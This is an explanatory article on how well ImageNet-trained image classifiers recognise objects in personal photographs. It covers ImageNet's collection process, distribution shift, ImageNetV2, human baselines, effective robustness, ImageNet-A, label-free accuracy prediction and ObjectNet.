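# How well ImageNet-trained classifiers recognise objects in personal photographs

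## What ImageNet contains and how a personal photograph differs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "coffee mug" or "tabby cat". For more than a decade, researchers have tested classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, usually on a subset with 1,000 categories. An ImageNet-trained classifier learned its categories from this collection, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a model already trained on other data. Its published accuracy is measured on pictures from the same sources as its training pictures. Photographs that people take of things in their own homes differ from these, so the published accuracy may not hold for them.

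ImageNet has a class for coffee mugs. If someone uses a phone to photograph a mug on a bathroom floor, in the evening and from standing height, whether an ImageNet-trained classifier labels it correctly depends partly on the mug and partly on how ImageNet's mug images were chosen.

### How the pictures got there

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Deng and colleagues searched for each set's words on several search engines. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Because an engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, they added longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average,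 many of them useless. When *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) repeated the Flickr search with ImageNet's keywords, about half of a sample of the results were unrelated to the class.

Deng and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to filter the candidate pictures. Workers saw a set of candidates beside a definition of the category and picked the ones that contained the object, regardless of clutter or partial concealment. Several workers voted on each picture, and it was kept only if a convincing majority accepted it. The label came from the search query, and workers could only accept or reject it. A worker on the mug task, for example, judged whether each picture contained a coffee mug but was not asked to name what it showed.

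By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The competition of that name, ILSVRC, used a smaller set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the competition's 2012 edition. That edition has 1,281,167 training pictures, with 732 to 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation pictures, with 50 per class. It also has 100,000 test pictures, but the organisers kept their labels secret, so researchers report accuracy on the validation set.

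The 1,000 classes are an odd selection. They include 120 breeds of dog, the iPod, valleys and volcanoes, and "coffee mug" and "cup" are separate classes, but there is no class for a toothbrush or a person.

### From photograph to label

A typical phone picture measures about 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, but most ImageNet classifiers take a small square image, often 224 by 224. The usual preparation shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps only the central square. The bathroom picture shrinks to 341 by 256, and cropping removes about a sixth of its width from each side. A mug near the edge is lost before the classifier runs. A mug in the middle that was 400 pixels across is now 34 across, and if it is about as tall as it is wide, it fills a little over 2% of the square. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average ImageNet category, the object fills 35.8% of the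 picture.

The network then converts the square into features, a long list of numbers that each measure how strongly some learned pattern is present. A final layer combines the features into one raw score z per class, and a standard formula turns the 1,000 raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A standard ImageNet classifier has no "none of these" label, so it assigns one of its 1,000 labels to a photograph of a toothbrush, even though "toothbrush" is not among them.

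Two families of network extract the features. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture. Its early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these over wider areas. One such network won the 2012 competition with an error of 16.4% (by the top-5 measure explained below), against 26.2% for the runner-up, and nearly every entrant had switched to the method within two years. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, commonly 196 of them, each 16 by 16 pixels. The 34-pixel mug overlaps three patches in each direction, or four in some positions. Each layer updates every patch using a mixture of all the patches, weighted by their content, so distant parts of the picture can affect each other from the first layer on. A transformer has fewer assumptions about images built into its design, and researchers often train it on a larger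 collection before fine-tuning it on ImageNet.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures whose highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. If the mug picture yields "toilet seat" at 0.31, "coffee mug" at 0.22 and "cup" at 0.14, it counts as wrong under top-1 and right under top-5. Russakovsky and colleagues explain the more lenient measure with a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry", so an algorithm cannot determine which fruit the label refers to. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that top-5 accuracy overstates a model's performance on pictures with a single object, where up to four of the five answers can be plainly wrong without lowering the score.

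### Why shared photographs resemble each other

Torralba and Efros described the problem early, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of twelve research collections to tell which collection a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. A classifier could still tell five collections apart when the pictures were cropped to show only cars, and was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The cars most recognisable as ImageNet's were racing cars.

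Torralba and Efros suggested several causes. Collectors select certain kinds of picture (selection bias), and photographers tend to take a given object in similar ways (capture bias). Labellers also disagree about what a category covers, and each collection has its own narrow sample of everything that is not the object. To measure the effect, they trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on the others. For finding pictures with cars, a classifier trained on ImageNet had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks pictures with the object above those without) of 57.4% on ImageNet and 34.4% on the other collections. For finding pictures with people, it had 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the others, because two of the others were very easy. A change in score between two collections therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the new pictures are and how hard they are. The 2011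 classifiers also used hand-designed features that deep networks have since replaced, so the sizes of these differences are weak evidence about current models.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) argues that sites like Flickr hold pictures people wanted to share, which leaves out many backgrounds, rotations, lighting conditions and partly hidden objects. Somebody who uploads a picture of a mug has probably stood it upright on a table in decent light with the handle showing, and few people upload a picture of a mug on the bathroom floor. The workers who voted on which images to include in ImageNet may have narrowed the range further, since a mug seen from straight above is easier to reject.

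### Distribution shift, and what a classifier relies on

Each way of gathering pictures makes some pictures common and others rare, a pattern statisticians call a distribution. Here D is the distribution behind ImageNet, D′ is the one behind people's phone pictures, and L(D) is the probability that a classifier mislabels a picture drawn from D. When D and D′ differ systematically, which is called distribution shift, pictures from D′ are out-of-distribution for a classifier that learned from D. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and call the difference L(D) − L(D′) the distribution gap. They distinguish it from two other reasons scores on two test sets can differ: luck in the sampling, and years of tuning models to the old test pictures.

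Even ImageNet's own validation set differs slightly from its training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the validation pictures date from up to three years after the training pictures. It also reports that the "canoe" class has canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set, and that 34 of the 50 validation pictures for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires.

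How much a shift reduces accuracy depends on which features the classifier uses. Core features are part of the object, such as a mug's rim, handle and hollow body, while spurious features tend to appear with it, such as a table or saucer. Training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, so a classifier can learn to treat a tabletop as evidence for "coffee mug". That may well raise its accuracy on ImageNet, but the evidence is missing when the mug is photographed on a bathroom floor.

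Tsipras and colleagues found a likely case of classifiers using one object to predict the label of another. They had people re-examine 10,000 validation pictures and found 2,156 with objects from more than one class. In 650 of those, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. Models still predicted the ImageNet label far more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random. One such label is "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet, in pictures where the military uniform is more prominent. Uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform", so a classifier can improve its accuracy by answering "pickelhaube" when it detects a uniform. This explanation is inferred from accuracy figures, as Tsipras and colleagues did not remove the uniform to see whether the answer changed.

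### What changes on the bathroom floor

The mug picture can depart from ImageNet's typical mug in several ways at once:

- The light comes from one yellowish ceiling lamp, and the photographer's shadow may fall across the mug.
- The pose may be unusual (the mug has tipped over), and so may the viewpoint. From above, the rim is a circle and can hide most of the body.
- The background is tile and bath mat.
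- The framing is careless, which matters more than it seems to, given the centre crop.
- Clutter surrounds the mug: a towel covers part of it, and a soap dispenser stands behind.
- The device adds its own lens, sensor and processing. Barbu and colleagues, who collected phone pictures from workers' homes, remark that indoor light and a cheap camera easily give an unrecognisable picture unless the photographer holds the phone steady.
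- The mug itself may be of a newer design. Recht and colleagues note that cars and mobile phones have changed a good deal since ImageNet's pictures were taken, and mugs have presumably changed less.

One error on such a photograph is not enough to identify which of these differences caused it. A controlled experiment has to change one difference and keep the others constant.

### When the label is the problem

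Some wrong answers are unrelated to these differences. If the classifier returns "toilet seat" and there is a toilet in the picture, it has named an object that is there. Calling a mug a "cup" is only a difference in wording. For the toothbrush, none of the labels the classifier can return is correct. Top-1 accuracy with a single label counts all of these the same as an answer like "bucket" when there is no bucket in the picture, which is the only plain failure of recognition among them.

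Many of ImageNet's own pictures also contain objects from several classes, and recent estimates of the share are higher than earlier ones. Tsipras and colleagues put it at more than a fifth. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reported about 16%, using the corrected validation labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). In March 2026, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reported roughly 40% for 625 relabelled classes. The fullest count so far is in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), for which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set. They found several valid classes in 33.3% of pictures and no ImageNet object in 3.8%. The estimates differ partly because some annotators looked harder than others. Volkov and colleagues first asked theirs to mark every visible object, but later asked only for objects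 that stand out at first viewing, because the labels had come to depend on how patiently each person zoomed in.

They also judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, whereas Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors in the 1,500 test pictures they checked. The voting procedure probably explains much of the difference. A worker shown a sidewinder and the words "Saharan horned viper" has little reason to object, and would need to know that "sidewinder" is also on the list. Volkov and colleagues also revised some class definitions, which may account for some of the rest.

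Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on pictures with several objects, and that the gap nearly disappeared when they accepted the name of any object present. But correcting the labels across the whole validation set changes the scores of ImageNet-trained classifiers less than the 12% might suggest. Volkov and colleagues report that the new labels raise top-1 accuracy by at most 1.2% for models trained on labelled images, compared with 5 to 6% for multimodal large language models, which take both pictures and text as input. One plausible reason is that ImageNet-trained classifiers had already learned the patterns in the old labels, including the errors, from training pictures labelled through the same process. People labelling their own photographs will not follow those patterns.

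## New photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure, and comparisons across many models

The mildest test of an ImageNet classifier on unfamiliar photographs uses new pictures of the same kind as ImageNet's. Recht and colleagues built such a test set, ImageNetV2, in 2019. They repeated ImageNet's searches on Flickr, kept only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers filter the results under closely matching instructions. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 pictures, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. Because they were collected by the same procedure, objects in unusual places, such as a mug on a bathroom floor, are probably about as rare in them as in ImageNet.

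Recht and colleagues tested more than 60 classifiers, and every one did worse on the new photographs than on the original ones, even though both sets were collected by ImageNet's procedure. Top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, the widely used convolutional network ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which places a 2018 system between the competition's best entries of 2013 (89%) and 2014 (93%).

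### Three possible reasons for the drop

Let L(S) be the share of the old test pictures that a classifier mislabels and L(S′) the share of the new ones. D is still the distribution behind ImageNet, and D′ is now the one behind the new pictures. The difference then splits into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The brackets hold, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalisation gap.

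The generalisation gap is the difference in accuracy that arises by chance from which pictures were sampled. With ten thousand pictures, the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy, and even a 99.99% interval extends only two, so chance cannot account for a difference of 11 points.

The adaptivity gap comes from years of choosing between designs by their scores on the same validation pictures, since a design could win partly because it happened to suit them. If that had inflated the scores much, the later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on new pictures than on old ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. In percentages, their results follow the line

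acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2

with a 95% interval for the slope of 1.07 to 1.19. Each extra point on ImageNet went with slightly more than a point on ImageNetV2. This doesn't rule out every form of adaptivity, as they acknowledge. If tuning had raised every model's old score by the same amount, the slope would look just the same, and detecting it would take new pictures from exactly the original distribution.

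That left the distribution gap as their main explanation, even though they had designed the new set to keep it as small as possible.

### Selection frequency

The workers' votes hinted at what had changed. Each task showed a worker 48 pictures and one class, and at least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who picked it as an example of the class. For example, all ten might pick a mug standing on a table, but only six might pick a mug seen from straight above. The tasks also included some of ImageNet's original validation pictures, whose selection frequency averaged 0.71.

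Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets from one pool of candidate images, using a different sampling rule for each. They checked all three by hand and removed pictures with wrong labels.

| Sampling rule | How it chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 | Average change in top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the original pictures of that class | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
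| Threshold0.7 | Any pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The figures given earlier are for MatchedFrequency, which is also what most people mean by ImageNetV2. Changing only the sampling rule shifted average top-1 accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

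Nobody votes on which personal photographs to keep. The person who took the bathroom picture knows that it shows their mug, and has no reason to delete the picture if a stranger would be unsure what the object is. A phone's photo library therefore probably has a larger share of low-frequency pictures than any of the three test sets. Recht and colleagues leave open what makes such pictures hard, but suggest small objects, filters such as sepia, and unusual poses as possible reasons.

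In the table, models did almost 12 points worse on the MatchedFrequency pictures than on the originals, even though the new pictures had a slightly higher average selection frequency (0.73 against 0.71). This is puzzling, because if selection frequency is a good guide to difficulty, matching it should have removed most of the drop.

### A flaw in the matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the puzzle to noise in the votes. They use coins as an analogy. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the trick coins, selects only the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand qualifies. It has the same record as a trick coin, but over the next ten flips it will land heads about five times.

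Ten votes likewise give only a rough estimate, ŝ, of a picture's true selection frequency s, the share of all workers who would pick it. A picture with seven votes out of ten might have a true frequency of 0.6 and some luck, or 0.8 and some bad luck. Bayes's rule gives the probability of each:

p(s | ŝ) = p(s) · p(ŝ | s) / p(ŝ)

The term p(s) describes how common each true frequency is in the pool the picture came from. The two pools differ because Flickr's search results include many poor matches, while ImageNet's pictures had already passed a vote. A Flickr picture with seven votes therefore probably received more than its true frequency would predict, while an ImageNet picture with the same count probably received fewer. As a result, pairing them by votes puts a harder picture in the new set.

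Engstrom and colleagues work out a simplified case in which true frequencies follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution in the Flickr pool and a slightly higher Beta(3, 2) distribution in ImageNet. If pictures are matched on n votes each, a fraction n/(n + 4) of the new set has ImageNet's frequencies, and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. The effectively unfiltered share is 29% with ten votes and 9% with 40. They chose these distributions to keep the algebra easy, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its real size.

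To measure the real difference in selection frequency, they collected new votes from 40 workers per picture, with original and ImageNetV2 pictures mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 pictures, which reverses the earlier order. They then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its pictures had the same selection frequencies as the originals. Reweighting by the 40 votes cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate, so they applied a standard correction, the jackknife, which recomputes the result with one worker's votes left out at a time. This brought the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

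The new votes came from better-paid workers with good approval records, which might have affected the comparison. But the 2019 votes also support the noise explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those votes per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause. The figure of 3.6 is less certain, since it depends on assumed curve shapes and ignores that some workers tick more readily than others. Accounting for this difference between workers would probably lower the figure further.

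The correction also weakens the case against adaptivity. The slope in their analysis falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it could now be slightly below 1, which would be the sign of over-tuning.

Classifiers lose about 12 points on these 10,000 pictures. Engstrom and colleagues attribute about 8 of those points to pictures whose labels fewer people would confirm. Most phones presumably hold plenty of such pictures, so the correction changes the explanation for the drop more than the accuracy people should expect on their own photographs.

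### People on the same pictures

A picture that some workers pass over might be hard for anyone. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by having five people do the full 1,000-class task. The five, all co-authors, first trained on validation pictures kept out of the test, because untrained people are likely to overlook some classes or confuse two breeds of terrier. They then labelled 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 1,000 ImageNetV2 pictures in random order over 28 days. An answer from a person or a model counted as correct if it matched any label that reviewers had accepted for the picture.

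| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| Best model in the comparison, first trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

No person's accuracy changed by as much as a point, while every model lost between 5 and 8 points. Scoring against a single label therefore caused part of the original 11-to-14-point drop, but much of the drop remains.

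Five authors are a small and unusual sample. Three of them had reviewed all the test pictures and their labels earlier in the project, and may have remembered some of them despite a six-month break from the data. Memory is an unlikely explanation for the pattern in the results, though, because it also appeared for the other two, D and E, who had never seen the pictures.

This is compatible with the result from Engstrom and colleagues, whose workers picked the ImageNetV2 pictures less often, because the two groups had different tasks. A paid worker glancing over a grid of 48 pictures could skip a mug they were unsure about, whereas the trained labellers had to give an answer for every picture. The ImageNetV2 pictures seem to be less obvious at a glance but recognisable to someone who looks carefully.

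The result for objects bears most directly on household photographs. Shankar and colleagues report that on the 590 of 1,000 classes that are inanimate objects, the best human labeller scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on ImageNet and 89% on ImageNetV2. Newer models have appeared since 2020, so the size of the gap between human and network is out of date. The labeller's score still shows that the pictures contained enough information for a correct answer.

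### Why the models fall on a line

It is odd that models with such different designs lose accuracy so predictably. Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how this could happen, but warn against taking it as the true explanation.

Suppose each picture i has a difficulty τᵢ, a single number, and each model j has a skill sⱼ. The chance that the model labels the picture correctly depends only on the difference between them:

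P(correct) = Φ(sⱼ − τᵢ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) falls below x. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is Φ(0), or 50%.

Now suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model's accuracy α is its average chance of success over the set. Let Z be a random number from the standard bell curve. Then Φ(sⱼ − τ) is the probability that Z is below sⱼ − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ is below sⱼ. The sum of two independent bell-curve variables is another bell-curve variable, in this case with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. So

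α = Φ( (sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Undoing Φ on both sides gives the accuracy on what statisticians call the probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(α) = (sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

With two test sets there are two such equations for each model, with the same skill in both. Solving the equation for the old set for sⱼ and substituting the result into the one for the new set removes the skill altogether:

Φ⁻¹(α_new) = u · Φ⁻¹(α_orig) + v

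u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)  and  v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The slope u depends on how spread out the difficulties are in the two sets, and the offset v depends on how much harder the new pictures are on average. Neither depends on the model, so all models lie on the same line.

Real accuracies fit a straight line better on the probit scale than on an ordinary one. Recht and colleagues included an old method based on hand-designed features (Fisher vectors), which scored 35.1% on ImageNet and 24.1% on ImageNetV2. Their straight line on the ordinary scale predicts an ImageNetV2 score of 18.8% for this method, while a line drawn on the probit scale through only AlexNet and the best model predicts 25.3%.

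The probit scale also changes what the slope of 1.11 means. If two test sets have equal spread (σ = 1) and the new pictures are harder by 0.45, a model with 80% on the old set gets 70% on the new one, and a model with 60% gets 47%. On ordinary axes the slope between those two points is 1.13, although the increase in difficulty is the same for both models. A slope above 1 can therefore arise even if better models are no less sensitive to the change.

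The account makes the strong assumption that pictures have the same order of difficulty for every model. A classifier trained on many cluttered indoor pictures might do well on the bathroom mug but no better than others on a studio shot of a racing car. A single number could not describe its skill, and it could lie off the line.

### Accuracy above the line

If models that score higher on ImageNet also score higher on new pictures, a high score on new pictures is weak evidence that a model's accuracy holds up when the pictures change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on new pictures, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new pictures, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage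 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Their remedy is to compare each model with the line. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with a standard accuracy of x reach. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, Recht's line gives a baseline of β(80) = 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If the classifier scores 73% there, its effective robustness is ρ = 73 − 68.6 = 4.4 percentage points. Taori and colleagues' value would differ slightly because they fit their baseline on a logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which curves much as the probit scale does.

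In 2020, Taori and colleagues assembled 204 ImageNet models and used the 78 trained in the standard way to fit a line relating accuracy on ImageNet's original test set to accuracy on new photographs. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect (r² = 1.00, where r² is the share of the variation the line accounts for). Another 86 models used some technique meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted pictures, and they gained little or nothing on new photographs. The main exceptions were some of the models trained on much more data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several first trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. However, a network trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google was 0.23 points below the line. Later models trained on web pictures with text rise further above it because of their training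 data.

Robustness to artificial changes in images was a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to noise, blur, simulated fog and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes calculated to cause an error, the correlation was −0.05.

A model above the line can still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues used sets of neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a person and scored each model on its worst answer in each set, much like testing it on several snaps of a mug taken in a row. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line on one of these video sets. But that training had also reduced their accuracy on ordinary frames, and ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored 8.5 points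 lower on the worst frame than the same network without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy on the shifted data between a model with a technique and the same model without it.

### Where the line doesn't carry over

Researchers often call this pattern "accuracy on the line", after a 2021 paper of that title by Miller, Taori and colleagues. It holds for other test sets too, but each has its own line. For ObjectNet, whose pictures people took in their own homes, Taori and colleagues found an r² of 0.95. For a set of YouTube video frames it was 0.83, perhaps because that set's categories correspond poorly to ImageNet's. Predicting a classifier's accuracy on a phone's photo library from its ImageNet score would therefore require a new line, fitted using labelled photographs from that library, rather than Recht's formula.

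ImageNet-A breaks the pattern because Hendrycks and colleagues used a single model, ResNet-50, to select its pictures. They downloaded labelled photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources, ran the model on them, and kept pictures that it got wrong. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on this set against ImageNet accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50's score. Models that score lower than ResNet-50 on ImageNet perform close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among models that score higher, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

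Low scores on ImageNet-A do not show that classifiers often fail on everyday photographs, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of this. The dataset's filter keeps only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-50's score does not depend on how common its failures are. If it labelled 6,000 of 10,000 phone pictures correctly, its score on a test set of the 4,000 errors would be 0%. If it labelled 9,900 correctly, its score on the remaining 100 would also be 0%.

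For any other model, the score on such a set is the share of ResNet-50's errors that it gets right. Estimating its accuracy on the whole collection takes two more numbers:

accuracy = P(ResNet-50 wrong) × accuracy on those pictures + P(ResNet-50 right) × accuracy on the rest

If ResNet-50 is wrong on 30% of the pictures, and a newer model is right on 40% of those and 95% of the others, the newer model's accuracy is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95, or 78.5%. Someone who tested it only on the pictures ResNet-50 got wrong would report 40%. ImageNet-A is useful for finding pictures that a certain kind of network gets wrong, but it can't provide ResNet-50's error rate on the full set or the newer model's accuracy on the pictures ResNet-50 gets right.

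### Predicting accuracy without labels

Most people have thousands of unlabelled photographs. Several methods are meant to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled pictures. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these methods in *ODP-Bench* on 29 shifted test sets, using 109 public classifiers for the ImageNet test sets.

One of the simpler methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new pictures uses its confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any label. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled ImageNet pictures above it equals the model's accuracy on those pictures. If 80% of ImageNet pictures exceed the threshold but only 62% of someone's phone pictures do, the predicted accuracy on the phone pictures is 62%. Another method counts how often the model agrees with other models, and a third checks whether the model's answer stays the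 same after small edits to the picture.

Yu and colleagues scored each method by the rank correlation between its predicted ordering of the models and their true ordering. For n models, this is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's predicted and true rank. A value of 1 means the two orderings are the same, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
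|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other models | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.197 |
| Share of pictures above a confidence threshold | 0.993 | 0.794 | 0.503 |
| Stability under small edits | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.818 |

The near-perfect values for ImageNetV2 are not very impressive, since ordinary ImageNet accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly there. ObjectNet's pictures, taken in homes and at odd angles, are closer to personal photographs, and 0.973 for agreement is encouraging. Agreement does badly on ImageNet-A, probably because similar networks share many of ResNet-50's errors and so can agree on wrong labels. Unlike these test sets, a real photo library also contains things with no ImageNet class, such as toothbrushes, and a confident wrong label for one would raise the predicted accuracy.

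Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, a preprint from September, dispense with the new photographs as well. Their score needs only ImageNet's validation pictures. They draw 2,000 pairs of pictures from the same class and 2,000 pairs from different classes, and measure how far apart a model's two lists of probabilities are in each pair (the squared distance between them). With SV as the average for same-class pairs and AV as the average for different-class pairs, the score is essentially

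STAMP = 1 − SV / AV

If same-class pairs average 0.3 and different-class pairs average 1.2, the score is 0.75. If a model's output for a mug changes a lot with the table, the light or the angle, its SV is larger, so its score is lower. Before measuring, Mahbub and Biswas rescale each model's raw scores so that its confidence better matches how often it is right.

Across 27 ImageNet models, the STAMP score had a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet and at least 0.905 with accuracy on four other shifted sets, which did not include ImageNetV2. Models that are accurate on ImageNet tend to have high STAMP scores anyway, so the partial correlation, which controls for ImageNet accuracy, is more informative. For ObjectNet, the preprint gives this as 0.949 in its results table and 0.935 in its text, without explaining the difference. If the result holds for other models, STAMP would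 be an easy way to choose between classifiers without taking any test photographs. It would not predict how many errors the owner of a photo library should expect, because the ranking would be equally good whether the best model labelled 90% of the library correctly or only 40%.

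## Photographs of household objects taken in random poses, rooms and viewpoints

ImageNetV2's pictures came from Flickr, so it contains only pictures that people chose to share. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues avoided this by paying people to photograph objects at home and telling them where and how to place each one. Their test set, ObjectNet, includes mugs and was photographed in rooms including washrooms, so it comes fairly close to a personal photograph of, for example, a mug on a bathroom floor. ImageNet-trained classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, compared with 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2.

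### How the workers took the pictures

Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for practical reasons (beds are hard to move, fire alarms are unsafe to handle, and people disagreed about what an armband is) and another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few workers had them. That left 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's and 200, including toothbrushes, do not.

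A Mechanical Turk worker scanned a code to open the task on a phone, saw ten object names and picked one they had at home, or asked for ten more. The system offered an object less often as its pictures accumulated, which kept the commonest objects from taking over. Workers got a short description but almost never a picture of the object, because an example might have steered them towards one kind of mug. The system then drew three instructions at random:

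- a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom)
- a viewpoint (from above, from the side, or at 45 degrees)
- one of 50 rotations, spread over all directions

Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the app showed a rectangular prism with faces labelled to match the object's sides, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the prism from the object's usual pose to the required one. The prism then stayed in the phone's camera view while the worker held or propped up the object to match it. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the target.

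Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures that 5,982 workers sent in. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen showing the object, taken by workers who didn't have the object itself. Barbu and colleagues removed these because most are very easy for classifiers to recognise. They give no accuracy figures, but the remark suggests that using a phone camera does little on its own to reduce accuracy when it photographs a typical picture of the object. They also removed pictures from places where many workers shared the same background (20%), and pictures with the wrong room, a face or private information (10%). Some pictures had more than one of these problems.

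ObjectNet's checkers were told to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so a picture could stay even if the object was hard to recognise. ImageNet, by contrast, included a picture only if workers voted for it. ObjectNet's labels also come from the person who handled the object.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its pictures to adjust a model's parameters. Each picture has a thin red border so that developers can spot it in a training collection, and testers must remove the border before running a model on the picture. According to *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)*, a resized copy on Hugging Face, the border in the original files is two pixels wide, not the one pixel given in their description, so testers who follow the description leave a red frame around every picture.

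### The drop, and how much a little training recovers

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes, so the choice of classes can't explain the drop. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29% overall, but 60 to 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, and under 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates. Newer networks did better on both sets without narrowing the gap, though models trained on much larger web collections have narrowed it since.

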